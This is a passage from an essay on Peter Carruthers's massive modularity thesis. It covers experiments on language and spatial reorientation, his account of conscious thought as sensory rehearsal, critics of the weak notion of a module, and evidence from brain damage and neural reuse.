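To check whether shadowing simply tires people and leaves them too little attention for the wall, the researchers had another 16 students clap back a changing rhythm. These students were less accurate while clapping than in silence, but across the four trials they still used the wall well above chance. In a separate test with 15 students, tapping out a rhythm or repeating it with the syllable "na" interfered with a visual search at least as much as shadowing speech did, so the rhythm task was probably no easier than shadowing.

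The researchers also checked whether people who were shadowing noticed the colour. They hid a sticker directly behind the blue wall or the white one, then carried both walls out of the room and asked 12 shadowing students which wall the sticker was behind. Most chose correctly. Several students in the earlier experiments said they had seen the blue wall and tried to use it, but couldn't. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that shadowing leaves people's memory for shape and for colour intact, and only prevents them from combining the two.

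### Evidence that language is not needed

Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the first experiment with 19 students. Using only the shape of the room would lead to about two correct choices in four trials, and these students averaged 2.68 while shadowing. So although shadowing made them worse, they were still using the blue wall.

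Ratliff and Newcombe suspected that shadowing had an effect in the original experiment because of the instructions, which told people only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. When another 19 students were told in advance exactly what the task was and had one practice trial, shadowing no longer had a significant effect. A spatial task impaired performance more than shadowing did. Sixteen students pictured a block letter and mentally went round its corners, saying "yes" or "no" according to where each corner was. While doing this, they found the keys 2.06 times in four, about as often as they would have using only the shape of the room. The students spoke their answers, so the task involved some language, but much less than repeating a newspaper article.

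If people need grammar to combine shape with colour, repeating real sentences should interfere more than repeating nonsense. Bek, Blades and colleagues (2009), in *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation*, compared the two in 24 adults. Those repeating prose were no less accurate than those repeating meaningless syllables, and if anything slightly more so. Accuracy in both conditions was well above 25%, the score for picking corners at random, but using shape alone would give 50%, so the comparison between prose and nonsense is more informative. A later study, *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, found that repeating prose disrupted adults only when the instructions were unclear and there were other things in view to distract them.

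Animals without language raise a different difficulty, because chickens, pigeons, monkeys and fish have all used both the shape of an enclosure and its colours or landmarks to find their way after being turned around. Some of these animals had a lot of training, which might explain part of their success. Carruthers also suggested that they might use the two kinds of information one after the other. A fish could first look for the red wall and then for the corner with a long wall on its left, without forming a single thought that combined colour with shape.

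This may be true of fish, but it weakens the case about people. If an animal can solve the task in two steps, an adult who solves it may not have combined anything either. The argument for language then depends on the shadowing effect and on the link with children's use of "left" and "right".

Room size also matters. In a study that Cheng and Newcombe describe in *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals*, four-year-olds in a small room chose the correct corner 35% of the time and the opposite one 41%. In a larger room, the figures were 57% and 23%. Carruthers suggested that a longer walk to the corner gives children time to think, and that some of them might be just learning to form the necessary sentence. But in an eight-by-twelve-foot room, even children aged 17 to 24 months use the coloured wall, and it is hard to believe they do it with phrases like "left of the blue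 wall".

Language probably helps people with this task when they are distracted or unsure what they are supposed to do. The evidence gives little support to the stronger claim that only language can combine the outputs of different modules.

### Rehearsal, broadcast and the next rehearsal

Mental rehearsal can combine information without depending on sentences. Carruthers suggested in 2002 that our ancestors could try out actions in their heads before they had language. Rehearsal became much more important in *The Centered Mind* (2015), his book about conscious thinking.

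When people act, their brains use the movement plan to predict what they are about to see, hear and feel. When people mentally rehearse an action, the brain makes the same prediction but holds back the instructions to the muscles. An athlete who rehearses a high jump can feel herself making the movements, and a person who rehearses a sentence hears it in inner speech. If the person attends to the resulting image, the workspace broadcasts it to the same systems that receive perceptions. Those systems' responses then influence what the person rehearses next.

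Suppose Mara is due at Jonas's flat for dinner at seven. It is half past six and raining, and she has to decide how to get there.

1. She wants to be on time, and she rehearses setting off on her bicycle. The workspace broadcasts an image of the road down the hill. A spatial system supplies the rest of the route. A system that deals with physical objects predicts that the brakes will slip in the wet, and memory brings back a skid she had there last winter. Evaluative systems respond to all this with a twinge of fear, and cycling loses its appeal.
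2. She rehearses walking to the bus stop instead, and pictures herself in the shelter. Memory supplies the time of the next bus, and a system for estimating quantities puts her arrival at about quarter past seven. The mindreading system, which works out what other people think and feel, predicts that Jonas will wonder whether she has forgotten. She feels uncomfortable, though less so than when she imagined the hill.
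3. Her discomfort draws her attention to Jonas, and she rehearses an utterance: "I could tell him I'm running late." The language system recovers the meaning of the sentence as it would if somebody else had spoken. Given this new information, the mindreading system predicts that he will turn the oven down and not mind, and the evaluative systems respond with relief.
4. She says to herself, "Right, I'll text him and get the bus", and reaches for her phone.

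No system in this example had to consider everything. The system that predicted the slippery brakes had no information about Jonas, and the mindreading system had none about brakes. Their results were combined over several cycles because each response affected how Mara felt about an option, and her feelings affected what she rehearsed next. Dividing the work among different modules would produce the same sort of cycle, as long as they could all receive the broadcasts.

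Rehearsal also removes a limitation of the simple practical-reasoning module. In that module, an ape's belief that the stream is cold has an effect only if it appears in a conditional leading to something the ape wants. If the ape first imagines wading in, the image can call up the memory of cold water, and the ape may look for a stone somewhere else.

Carruthers thinks that many other animals rehearse actions in this way and respond emotionally to the results. People have far more concepts for interpreting their images, can rehearse speech as well as movement, and learn from their culture how they should reason. For example, a person who has learned to check a sum can use inner speech to make sure they do it.

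The later account also changes what images can contain. In 2002 Carruthers argued that a visual image could not by itself combine the results of conceptual modules, because vision sends information to those modules and gets nothing back. By 2015 he thought that concepts could become part of an image through signals going in both directions. Both seeing and imagining a palm tree on a beach involve recognising it as a palm tree.

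### Why beliefs and decisions stay outside the workspace

Mara's last sentence sounds like a decision. Carruthers denies that it is one. In his view the decision to take the bus was unconscious, as were the decisions to rehearse each action and each sentence before it. His reasons come from research on attention and working memory, the system that keeps information active for a short time while a person uses it. In outline, *The Centered Mind* argues:

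1. A mental state is access conscious if the workspace broadcasts it to many other systems.
2. The workspace broadcasts only what a person attends to. People often miss things in plain sight when their attention is elsewhere, and damage to or magnetic stimulation of the brain areas that control attention can stop them from seeing things.
3. Attention works by strengthening some activity and suppressing other activity in mid-level sensory areas, which process features such as colour and movement after the earliest stages of perception.
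4. So a state can enter the workspace only as part of something sensory, either a perception or an image.
5. Abstract concepts are amodal, meaning that they are not in the format of any sense. They can enter the workspace only when the brain binds them into a perception or an image.
6. Beliefs, goals and decisions are amodal too, and cannot enter it as such. They affect conscious thought from outside, by influencing what people attend to and what they rehearse.

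The argument concerns access consciousness, although Carruthers also identifies phenomenal consciousness with the nonconceptual part of broadcast content. In *On central cognition*, Carruthers (2014) concludes that the central mind has no workspace in which "goals, decisions, intentions, or non-sensory judgments can be active". He partly exempts judgements that are part of perception, such as seeing a shape as a rabbit.

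Carruthers argues against a second workspace for purely abstract thought, which would be consistent with the first five steps. If people had one, he says, they would know their own beliefs and goals directly, without interpreting themselves, and measures of intelligence would reflect the capacity of two workspaces. He thinks the evidence is against both predictions.

Carruthers also concludes that people actively produce everything in the stream of consciousness. As he explains in *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking* (2015), a thought that seems to come from nowhere results from an unconscious decision to attend to or rehearse something. We feel in control when we know the goal behind the decision, and feel that the thought happened to us when we don't.

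### The critics

In *Being in the Workspace, from a Neural Point of View*, the philosopher Wayne Wu doubts the inference from attention to the contents of the workspace. Wu grants that sensory areas may be active whenever people use working memory. But these areas might supply the information people think with, as Carruthers believes, or they might only relay signals from attention-control systems to the areas that store concepts, in which case the concepts could enter the workspace directly. Brain scans would show the same activity in visual areas either way.

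Wu also points out that workspace theorists do not describe the workspace as a fixed place in the brain. Dehaene and Claire Sergent wrote in 2004 that its boundaries shift as different circuits join and leave. If that is right, the neurons that encode a belief could join for as long as a task needed them. To rule this out, Carruthers would have to show where the brain keeps abstract concepts, what those areas connect to, and whether they ever supply information to the workspace when sensory activity does not. Wu thinks neuroscientists do not yet know enough to answer these questions.

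Wu's last complaint is that Carruthers never explains what it means to bind a concept into an image. If it means that the two are active together and both send information onwards, which is the most natural reading, then the concept has its own route into the workspace. When a reader asked Carruthers how binding works, he said he wished he knew. His best guess was that the neurons encoding the concept begin to fire in time with those encoding the image, so that when attention selects the image, the concept goes with it. This mechanism is possible, but it does not show that a concept could never enter the workspace alone.

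Carruthers's argument from self-knowledge may help him here. If beliefs could enter the workspace directly, it would be surprising that people so often misjudge their own reasons. But a belief might be in the workspace only sometimes, and people might misjudge their reasons mainly when the relevant belief is not there.

The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff finds a gap elsewhere in the argument. The research on attention supports, at most, the claim that a belief needs sensory activity in order to take part in conscious thinking. Carruthers needs the stronger claim that anything taking part in conscious thinking is itself sensory. A belief might remain abstract and still take part with the help of an image.

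Chudnoff also asks what it would take for a goal to appear in someone's thinking. Since a goal is a lasting state and thinking consists of events, the most we could expect is an event that represents the goal. Saying to oneself "I'd like to take public transport" seems to be such an event. The common-sense view may require no more than this, in which case Carruthers has not refuted it.

Carruthers has a reasonable reply. He holds that a state is a goal because of what it does, which is to lead people to look for ways of achieving it. The sentence in inner speech can have that effect only if other systems interpret it and respond, and a person can say the same words without having the goal. It seems partly a question about words whether we should say that the goal was absent from conscious thought or that the sentence made it present. The disagreement with Wu is about how the brain works,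 and researchers could in principle settle it.

A reader of Carruthers's 2015 summary offered themselves as a counterexample. They reported an unusually broad form of aphantasia, the inability to form mental images. They had inner speech, but when awake they could not imagine sights, tastes, smells, touches or any sounds other than words. Yet they could think of the dragon Smaug and then of the dragon Puff, and were conscious of a difference between the two that did not seem sensory.

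Carruthers replied that introspection is a poor guide. If the reader really had no imagery of touch, he argued, they should be unable to compare two strokes on the arm a few seconds apart. He also suggested that the images might be very unspecific. Someone who sets out to think about Smaug might have only a faint, vaguely dragon-like image, to which the brain binds the concept of Smaug, and might not report it because it seems irrelevant. The reader answered that they could tell which stroke was longer, but said it felt like measuring each one as it happened and then comparing the measurements.

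Carruthers accepted that his theory rules out any broadcast concept without a sensory component, so the theory makes a prediction. But if the images can be too faint for people to notice, people's reports about their own minds cannot test that prediction. Researchers would have to look for sensory activity while people with aphantasia think, and would then face Wu's question about what that activity was doing.

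### Why the format is sensory

It would be odd to design a mind that used a sensory format for abstract thought. People think about God, arithmetic and the validity of arguments, none of which looks or sounds like anything. Writing in 2015, before systems built on large language models became common, Carruthers remarked that when AI designers build systems to reason about such subjects, they use representations as abstract as the subjects themselves rather than sensory ones. He took this to show that abstract reasoning does not in general require images, and that people's reliance on them needs a special explanation.

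Carruthers's explanation is evolutionary. Every animal receives more information than it can use, so it has to select some. All mammals have attention networks that correspond to ours, and birds have networks that partly do. Carruthers thinks these networks first selected perceptions and broadcast them, which allowed an animal's many systems to respond to the same thing. Later they also kept a perception active after its object had gone out of sight, brought back memories, and supported the rehearsal of actions. An animal could then work out, for example, that dropping stones into a tube would raise the water. When people began to think about abstract matters, they had to use the workspace they already had, which accepted only sensory material.

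Carruthers compares this with having four limbs. Our ancestors would not have evolved another arm even if they had often needed a third hand, because the body plan of mammals was too deeply established to change. The comparison may exaggerate how hard it would have been to evolve a direct route from conceptual areas into the workspace. That route would need new connections between existing parts of the brain, which seems a smaller step than a new limb. The history of attention helps explain why human thought relies heavily on images, but it doesn't show whether evolution ever added a direct route.

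## The objection that the weak notion says too little

The cycle of rehearsal and broadcast requires little of the systems it connects. Several critics say that Carruthers adds hardly anything by calling these systems modules, because a module in his weak sense is little more than a part of the mind.

### Clayton's modularity

Wilson objects to how Carruthers shortened Fodor's list. Some of the features Carruthers dropped, such as shallow outputs, conflict with the claim that the whole mind is modular. But he dropped others, such as speed and innateness, only because processes like reasoning and remembering might lack them. Wilson calls this lowest-common-denominator reasoning and argues that it would justify removing every feature on the list, including domain specificity.

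Wilson calls the result "Clayton's modularity". The name comes from a 1980s Australian advertising campaign for a non-alcoholic drink, and Wilson explains it as "the modularity you have when you're not having any modularity". Carruthers did keep something from the list, since dissociability is close to Fodor's characteristic breakdown. But Wilson thinks that even "dissociable functional component" means little more than "faculty" or "part", and a thesis about modularity has to say more than that the mind has many parts.

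Miłkowski (2008), in *When Weak Modularity Is Robust Enough?*, makes the worry more precise by asking what a function is. Robert Cummins held that a part's function is whatever it contributes to the abilities of the whole system. In that sense, every neuron has a function, and so does every atom in it. A neuron can also die while its neighbours go on working. Any brain with enough neurons would then be massively modular, and we could know this without doing any psychology. Carruthers can't avoid this by counting only functions that natural selection has produced, since he allows for learned modules.

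People who reject modularity can also accept the weak notion. Prinz denies that even perception and language are modular in Fodor's sense, partly because context affects what people hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "eel". Listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle, and "peel" if it mentioned an orange. This is evidence against encapsulation, but it doesn't affect whether speech perception is a weak module. Brain damage can still take away someone's grasp of complex grammar and spare their other abilities. As Miłkowski points out, Prinz could accept modules of this kind and still reject massive modularity as most people understand it.

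Wilson gives an example of how this blurs real disagreements. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich explain mindreading by a "motley array of mechanisms". People sometimes apply a theory of how minds work, sometimes simulate the other person, and sometimes simply assume that others believe what they do. Nichols and Stich distance themselves from talk of modules. Carruthers nevertheless treats their account as a description of part of a massively modular mind, and explains their reluctance by saying that they had Fodor's notion of a module in mind. Wilson replies that a model of mindreading is not the same as a module for mindreading. If any model with several components supports massive modularity, it is hard to see what a psychologist could propose that would count against it.

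### Thin and thick modules

A defender might answer that modules have further properties that the definition leaves out. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, argue that this answer replaces one problem with another. Their chapter is a reply to Carruthers, but it criticizes evolutionary psychology in general. They distinguish "thin" notions of a module, which require little more than a separate ability, from "thick" ones that add encapsulation, innateness or the capacity to evolve independently. They argue that claims about thin modules are probably true but uninteresting, while the more interesting claims about thick modules have little evidence behind them for abilities such as detecting cheats.

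Their argument depends on the claim that a system can have one of these properties without the others. If an injury can remove a system while leaving the rest intact, that system still need not be encapsulated, and natural selection may have been unable to change it without changing its neighbours. So evidence that a system has one property is not evidence that it has the others.

Woodward and Cowie think evolutionary psychologists often overlook this, and they give Cosmides and Tooby's work on cheating as an example. In the experiments, people had to work out whether someone had broken a conditional rule. They did better when the rule was about a social exchange, such as having to give something up in return for a benefit. The results show that people reason differently about different subjects, but not that they reason about cheats with a separate, encapsulated and innate system, as the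 hypothesis of a cheater-detection module requires.

Even counting thin modules is difficult if one starts from abilities. Judging how many objects are in view requires picking out the objects, which requires perceiving edges and depth, which requires detecting boundaries of colour and brightness. Each of these smaller tasks also contributes to other abilities. A theorist could count one module here or half a dozen, because the description of the ability doesn't determine which count is correct.

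Carruthers is less vulnerable to this criticism than most, because he acknowledges that different arguments support different notions of a module. But he still has to show that the systems that can be damaged separately are also the ones that use little information.

Beaulac (2014) argues in *Back to the Fodor-modules* that the weak notion of a module is less informative than Fodor's. A chemist who learns that a substance is a non-metal can predict a few things about it, but far more if she learns that it is oxygen. Similarly, someone who learns that a system is a Fodorian module can expect it to be fast, automatic and closed to introspection, whereas someone who learns that it is a weak module can expect only that it has a function and might break down separately. Beaulac doesn't mind if people use "module" for both, but he objects that Carruthers replaced Fodor's notion when he could have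 kept it for one important type of module.

Fodor allowed a module to lack some of his nine features, and Beaulac tries to make sense of this with an idea from the philosopher Richard Boyd. Some scientific categories have no single defining feature. Their members share a cluster of properties because a common cause keeps them together, though a particular member may lack one or two. Fodorian modules might form such a category.

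This proposal requires that the properties tend to occur together, which Woodward and Cowie deny. Beaulac admits that nobody has yet found the common cause. The two positions may still be compatible, since Fodor's features could cluster in vision and hearing, where Beaulac mainly wants to use the notion, but not in reasoning. That would be a good reason to keep a separate word for Fodorian modules, but it would not show that the weak notion is empty.

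### Carruthers's replies

Carruthers complained in 2004 that many philosophers were "strangely fixated" on Fodor's analysis and used it to attack more ambitious theories. He repeated the charge in the title of his 2008 reply to Cowie, Wilson and the philosopher Edouard Machery, *On Fodor-Fixation, Flexibility, and Human Uniqueness*. Fodor designed his list for input systems, so systems for reasoning unsurprisingly fail to match it.

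Wilson answers this objection by pointing to the history of the debate. Cosmides proposed a module for social exchange in 1989, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in 1994 that modules could handle concepts. Both had in mind something close to Fodor's notion, including domain specificity and encapsulation. Carruthers can defend a weaker thesis, but even if he succeeds, he has not shown that they were right.

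Carruthers anticipated the objection in the book. He suggested that the label matters less than his specific proposals about how minds work. Wilson agrees that the proposals are worth considering under any name, but replies that Carruthers presents the book as a defence of massive modularity, so it is fair to ask what the phrase means. Carruthers also observed that biologists and theorists of complex systems use "module" in a sense that does not come from Fodor, for a part of an organism that can change without disturbing the others. Wilson calls this a powerful appeal. It gives the weak notion a respectable origin but leaves open how informative the notion is about minds.

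Carruthers's most direct reply is that the weak thesis isn't "anodyne", because it could have been false. It would be false if personal memory were inseparable from the rest of the mind.

We can test this objection by describing a mind that the thesis rules out. Imagine an animal with 1,000 brain cells that can recognise faces, judge quantities, remember its past and plan routes. Each ability uses all 1,000 cells equally. An injury that destroys 100 cells makes the animal roughly a tenth worse at everything, and no injury can take away its memory and leave the other abilities intact. This animal would have four abilities without having four modules.

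Woodward and Cowie recall that by the 1940s neurophysiologists had concluded that memory was spread over the whole brain. Then surgeons removed much of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. He still remembered most of his earlier life and could hold new information for a few seconds, but he could no longer form lasting memories. The discovery that one kind of memory could fail on its own was important, so the claim that memory has dissociable parts can't be trivial.

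The weak notion still excludes less than Carruthers needs. Suppose a mind has separate systems for sight, hearing and movement, and one large reasoning system that works like the brain of the imaginary animal. Fodor expected something like this. He thought any part of the reasoning system's brain tissue might serve as well as any other, because every process in it has access to nearly all the information. But this system has a function, settling what to believe, and a person might lose it and still see. It is therefore a weak module, so the whole mind consists of weak modules, even though massive modularity was meant to rule out this kind of mind.

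Carruthers can exclude it only by adding claims about how many modules there are and how they are arranged. He does so in his 2008 reply, which Villena quotes in *Massive Modularity* (2023). There he describes the mind as a hierarchy in which "all but the bottom layer of modules" are made of smaller modules, and adds that almost all modules are domain specific, that most are innate, and that some are encapsulated in Fodor's sense. With these additions the thesis has a great deal of content and could be wrong in many ways. But each addition is a separate empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

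The definition also does not specify how selective an impairment must be. Real injuries rarely remove one ability completely and leave the others untouched. If an injury made a person 40 per cent worse at remembering and 10 per cent worse at everything else, we could not tell from the definition whether memory was dissociable.

### Near-decomposability

Miłkowski thinks Carruthers already relies on a stricter notion than the one he states. In practice Carruthers counts only parts that persist or recur as modules, and he looks for evidence in brain injuries and in the minds of related species. Miłkowski tries to make this stricter notion explicit with an idea from Herbert Simon, whose example of the watchmakers Carruthers uses in the argument from design.

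Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact much more within themselves than with one another. He illustrated this with the flow of heat through a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, while the rooms take much longer to reach the same temperature. Over a short period, one can predict what will happen in a room without considering the rest of the building. Over a longer period, one also has to consider the other rooms, but only their average temperatures.

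We can apply the same idea to a very small mind with four processes, two for vision and two for language. The invented numbers below show how many signals each pair exchanges per second.

| | Edges | Shapes | Speech sounds | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edges** | – | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| **Shapes** | 90 | – | 3 | 4 |
| **Speech sounds** | 2 | 3 | – | 80 |
| **Grammar** | 1 | 4 | 80 | – |

The two visual processes exchange 90 signals with each other, and the two linguistic processes exchange 80. The four pairs that combine a visual process with a linguistic one exchange only 2 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 10. So 170 of the 180 signals, about 94 per cent, stay within vision or within language, and the system divides naturally into two modules.

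Suppose instead that each of the six pairs exchanges 30 signals. The total is still 180, but only 60, or a third, stay within vision or language. Any other way of sorting the four processes into two pairs would give the same share, so there is no reason to group edges with shapes rather than with grammar. This second mind might perform the same four jobs as the first. A functional decomposition, which divides a system by the jobs it does, would then be the same for both minds. A structural decomposition, which is based on how the parts interact, yields two modules in the first mind and none in the second.

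Miłkowski therefore holds that we identify modules by structural decomposition. A module's functions depend on its organisation and its place in the system, and one module may have several functions. For example, a person can learn to write with a black ballpoint and with a white one, and the black one is harder to find in a dark room. If every ability we can describe had its own module, these two abilities would require two modules. But the same processes control handwriting in both cases, so the structural approach identifies only one set of processes.

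The criterion also becomes harder to meet as the number of modules grows. In a mind with 100 modules like those in the table, each made of two processes, every process would have one partner inside its module and 198 processes outside it. If it exchanged 2.5 signals per second with each outside process, which is the average in the table, it would exchange 495 per second with the rest of the mind and only 80 or 90 with its partner. Most of its traffic would be external, although each external link was weak. A massively modular mind can therefore be nearly decomposable only if most of its modules have hardly any direct contact with one another.

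Real brains may not meet this condition. Woodward and Cowie discuss a well-known map of the macaque's visual system, which shows 32 areas of the cortex and 197 of about 500 possible links between them. Each area is linked to about 12 of the other 31 on average, and most links carry signals in both directions. Woodward and Cowie ask whether areas so closely connected can be distinct modules, and say that anyone who thinks modularity comes in degrees should provide a way to measure it. Near-decomposability suggests a way, but the map alone isn't enough to apply it, because it shows which areas are linked but not how much passes between them. If a few links carried nearly all the signals, the visual system could still be nearly decomposable.

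Near-decomposability alone does not rule out every trivial case. The parts of a neuron interact far more with one another than with the parts of other neurons, so the neuron would count as a module again. Miłkowski also requires that a change in a module make a detectable difference to what the whole organism can do. A single neuron might meet this requirement in a very simple animal, but not in a person.

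Miłkowski also requires a description of the module's computations. Gossip, for example, occurs in every culture, probably appears at a certain age, and affects how people behave. To show that a gossip module exists, a psychologist would have to say what information it takes in, how it represents and processes that information, and where it sends the results. Neuroscientists would then have to find a relatively isolated mechanism that does this. Otherwise gossip is only an ability, which may well depend on several modules. Miłkowski concedes that no current theory of modules meets this requirement. His notion is not trivial, but for now we cannot use it to say with confidence which modules people have.

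Villena argues that near-decomposability is not enough for modularity in psychology. He holds that cognitive modules must also be encapsulated, in either the narrow or the wide sense, and that encapsulation does not follow from the way a system divides into parts. He is right that it doesn't follow. A system that rarely receives outside signals will usually draw on little outside information, which resembles wide-scope encapsulation, but one rare signal could carry any belief in the mind. Still, this counts against Miłkowski only if encapsulation belongs in the definition of a module. Wide-scope encapsulation can't distinguish modules from other frugal processes, but the pattern of interaction might.

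### Massive modularity as a method of discovery

Villena finds the arguments for massive modularity unconvincing, but thinks the idea is still useful for generating hypotheses. A researcher starts with a problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors probably faced, imagines a mechanism that natural selection might have produced to solve it, and derives a prediction that would seem unlikely without the hypothesis. For instance, if anger evolved as a means of bargaining for better treatment, people should be less angry with someone who harmed them to gain a large benefit than with someone who did the same harm for a small one, and experiments have confirmed this.

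The method can lead researchers to conflicting hypotheses. Some have treated homicide as an adaptation and others as a by-product of adaptations for something else. It will also mislead them wherever one mechanism evolved to serve several purposes. Villena thinks the method is useful as long as it produces a manageable number of rival hypotheses and researchers can find predictions that distinguish them.

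He accepts that a successful prediction supports only the particular hypothesis and does not show that the mind is massively modular. Even that support may be limited. The result about anger fits the idea that anger has a bargaining function, but it doesn't show that a separate system produces anger. A general-purpose reasoner that took other people's motives into account might respond in the same way. To find out whether anger has its own module, even in the weak sense, researchers would need evidence that anger can be damaged or changed separately.

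## Brain damage, shared parts and what makes modules separate

Most of the evidence that one ability can fail while others survive comes from people with brain injuries and developmental disorders. This evidence matters a great deal to Carruthers because he requires only that a module have a specific function and be dissociable from other systems. Functions are easy to find, so dissociability is the harder requirement to meet. If brain systems shared so many parts that they could not fail separately, little would remain of his weak notion of a module.

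### Single and double dissociations

Two hypothetical stroke patients, Ana and Boris, take two tests. In one, they judge whether sentences are grammatical, and in the other, they identify which part of a machine has broken. Healthy people score about 95 out of 100 on both.

| | Grammar | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 30 | 93 |
| **Boris** | 94 | 35 |

Ana's scores alone are a single dissociation, in which one ability fails and another survives. They don't prove that grammar has a system of its own, because the grammar test might just be more demanding. Suppose both tests draw on a single pool of 100 units of brain power, and that the grammar test needs 80 units and the machine test needs 40. A stroke that destroys half the pool leaves 50 units, which is enough for the machine test but too little for the grammar test.

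Boris's scores rule this out, because a loss from a single pool could not take away the less demanding ability and spare the more demanding one. Two patients with opposite patterns form a double dissociation, which is much better evidence that the abilities depend on different things.

A double dissociation still doesn't prove that there are two modules. Suppose grammar depends 80 per cent on an area at the front of the brain and 20 per cent on one at the back, and reasoning about machines has the opposite proportions. Damage to the front area would then mostly affect grammar, and damage to the back area would mostly affect reasoning about machines. This would be a double dissociation, even though both areas serve both abilities.

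In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut described a computer model that behaved rather like this. The model, a neural network, read words by way of their meanings and had no separate components for different kinds of word. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage to another set could do the reverse.

Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, cites Plaut's work and holds that double dissociations alone do not support any inference about how the brain divides up its functions. That seems slightly too strong, because a double dissociation does rule out a brain in which every cell contributes equally to everything. It shows that parts of the brain differ in some way, but modules are only one kind of difference that would produce it.

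### The patients and disorders that Carruthers cites

Ana resembles a real patient Carruthers describes, a man with severe agrammatic aphasia, which is a loss of grammar caused by brain damage. He could still understand what other people were thinking and was good at reasoning about physical causes, for example when finding the fault in a complicated machine.

His case is good evidence that people can reason about causes and about other minds without grammar. It fits a single pool only if grammar needs more of that pool than diagnosing a machine does, which is possible, but nothing in the case suggests it. But the case doesn't help to separate causal reasoning from social reasoning, because he kept both.

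Carruthers also cites evidence that brain damage can remove the ability to reason about plants and animals and leave everything else intact. In another case, which is relevant to the proposed cheater-detection module, damage impaired reasoning about social contracts but not about risks. A difference in logical difficulty is unlikely to explain this result, because psychologists can give a rule about what someone must do to receive a benefit the same logical form as a rule about taking a precaution. But Carruthers mentions no patient with impaired reasoning about risks and intact reasoning about social contracts.

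For developmental disorders, his summary gives a remarkably neat pattern:

| | Language | Understanding other minds | Physical and spatial thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specific language impairment** | Impaired | Normal | Normal |
| **Autism** | Normal | Impaired | Normal |
| **Williams syndrome** | Normal | Normal | Impaired |

Any two rows of the table make a double dissociation. Specific language impairment and autism, for example, separate language from the understanding of other minds. If the table were accurate, all three abilities would dissociate from one another. Carruthers concludes that, roughly speaking, "everything dissociates from everything else".

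He adds that the data are bound to be messy, because one gene can affect several functions and one injury can damage several systems. The disorders do not fit the table neatly. Many autistic children start to speak late and some never do, and children with Williams syndrome usually speak late too. A developmental disorder also affects the brain while it is still growing, so a child may reach a normal score on a language test by unusual means. The score therefore does not show that the child's language system developed normally.

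Anderson points out that highly specific deficits are the exception in adults with brain injuries too, and that some of the most famous patients had several problems, one of which was the most obvious. The best cases therefore support particular separations, such as the one between grammar and causal reasoning, but give much less support to the general claim that everything dissociates from everything else.

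### Anderson's surveys of brain imaging

Anderson's main argument concerns healthy brains. He distinguishes functional modularity from anatomical modularity. Functional modularity is the claim that the mind consists of specialised subsystems that can change separately, and anatomical modularity adds that each subsystem has a small piece of the brain to itself. He argues that neural reuse, the use of the same brain region in several cognitive tasks, shows that anatomical modularity is false and makes functional modularity doubtful.

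Anderson expects brain circuits to be reused because evolution can often meet a new need more easily by recombining old circuits than by building new ones. Broca's area, for instance, is best known for its role in language, but it is also active when people prepare movements, recognise actions or process music. He suggests that a circuit has a fairly fixed low-level operation, which he calls its "working", and that the brain uses this operation for many tasks.

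To find out how common reuse is, he used a database of 2,603 studies that used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. Each study subtracted the activity recorded during a control task from the activity recorded during an experimental task. In a study of language, for example, the subtraction should remove the activity involved in merely seeing the words.

Anderson sorted the experiments into eleven domains:

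- carrying out, inhibiting and observing actions
- vision and hearing
- attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning

He left out studies that belonged to more than one domain, and activity more than 13 millimetres from the centre of any region on his map. That left 1,469 experiments and 10,701 points of activity. He then divided the cortex into 998 small regions and counted the domains in which each was active.

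Of the 968 regions that were active at all, 889, or 92 per cent, were active in at least two domains. The average was 4.3 domains out of 11. When he used 66 larger regions instead, the average rose to 9.1, and only one region was active in a single domain. But one of his earlier analyses had found that each domain had its own pattern of regions that tended to be active together, which suggests that tasks differ less in which regions they use than in how those regions work together.

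The exact averages mean little because the survey had only about eleven points of activity for each region. One stray result could easily add a domain, and more experiments might have revealed further uses. Each region is also large enough that it could contain two groups of neurons with quite different functions. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, or about 16 million for each of the 998 regions.

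Activity in a region also does not prove that the region contributes to the task, since it might only be receiving signals from areas that do. Anderson accepts this and recommends combining scans with magnetic stimulation. If disrupting a region this way impairs two tasks, the region probably helps with both. *Network Modularity as a Foundation for Neural Reuse* (2022) argues that the evidence cited by Anderson and others is not enough to support the main principles of neural reuse, and that methods from network science can help fill the gap. Still, coarse measurement probably does not explain the whole pattern, and strict anatomical modularity looks unlikely.

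Carruthers can accept this, because he doesn't require strict localisation. In his 2006 book he welcomed Anderson's early work and predicted that modules would share parts wherever sharing was efficient. Anderson thinks this concession undermines massive modularity. He suggests that the brain is more like a boom-box, whose radio and tape player share knobs, transistors and chips, than like Carruthers's hi-fi. Changing a chip to improve the radio may also change how the tapes sound.

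His example from education is that children understand what they read better if they handle objects as they read, which suggests that the systems for language and movement affect each other. But two separate systems could affect each other by exchanging signals. The example supports the boom-box comparison only if the effect comes from parts that both systems use.

### How modules can share parts and still come apart

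Ritchie and Carruthers reply that massive modularity is compatible with the kinds of reuse that Anderson's data support. Two modules can share some parts and still be dissociable, because damage to a part that only one of them uses will leave the other working.

They even say that two modules could share every processing part and differ only in how the parts connect. With four parts, A, B, C and D, one module could send signals from A to B to C to D, and the other from C to A to D to B. The modules would have no connection in common, so cutting the link from A to B would stop only the first, whereas destroying A would stop both.

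The same reasoning applies to the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. It also responds to cars and birds, so researchers have long argued about its real function. On Ritchie and Carruthers's view, it can belong to several larger modules. One might use its output to identify a person, and another to determine how to treat them.

The limiting case raises a problem. Part A sends its output to B in the first module and to D in the second. If it always sent its output to both, running one module would activate part of the other. Ritchie and Carruthers raise this problem for reuse. Anderson replies that a network with fixed connections can still direct its signals selectively, and he cites a model of how it might do so. Nobody has shown that the brain works this way, but Ritchie and Carruthers need some such mechanism as much as Anderson does.

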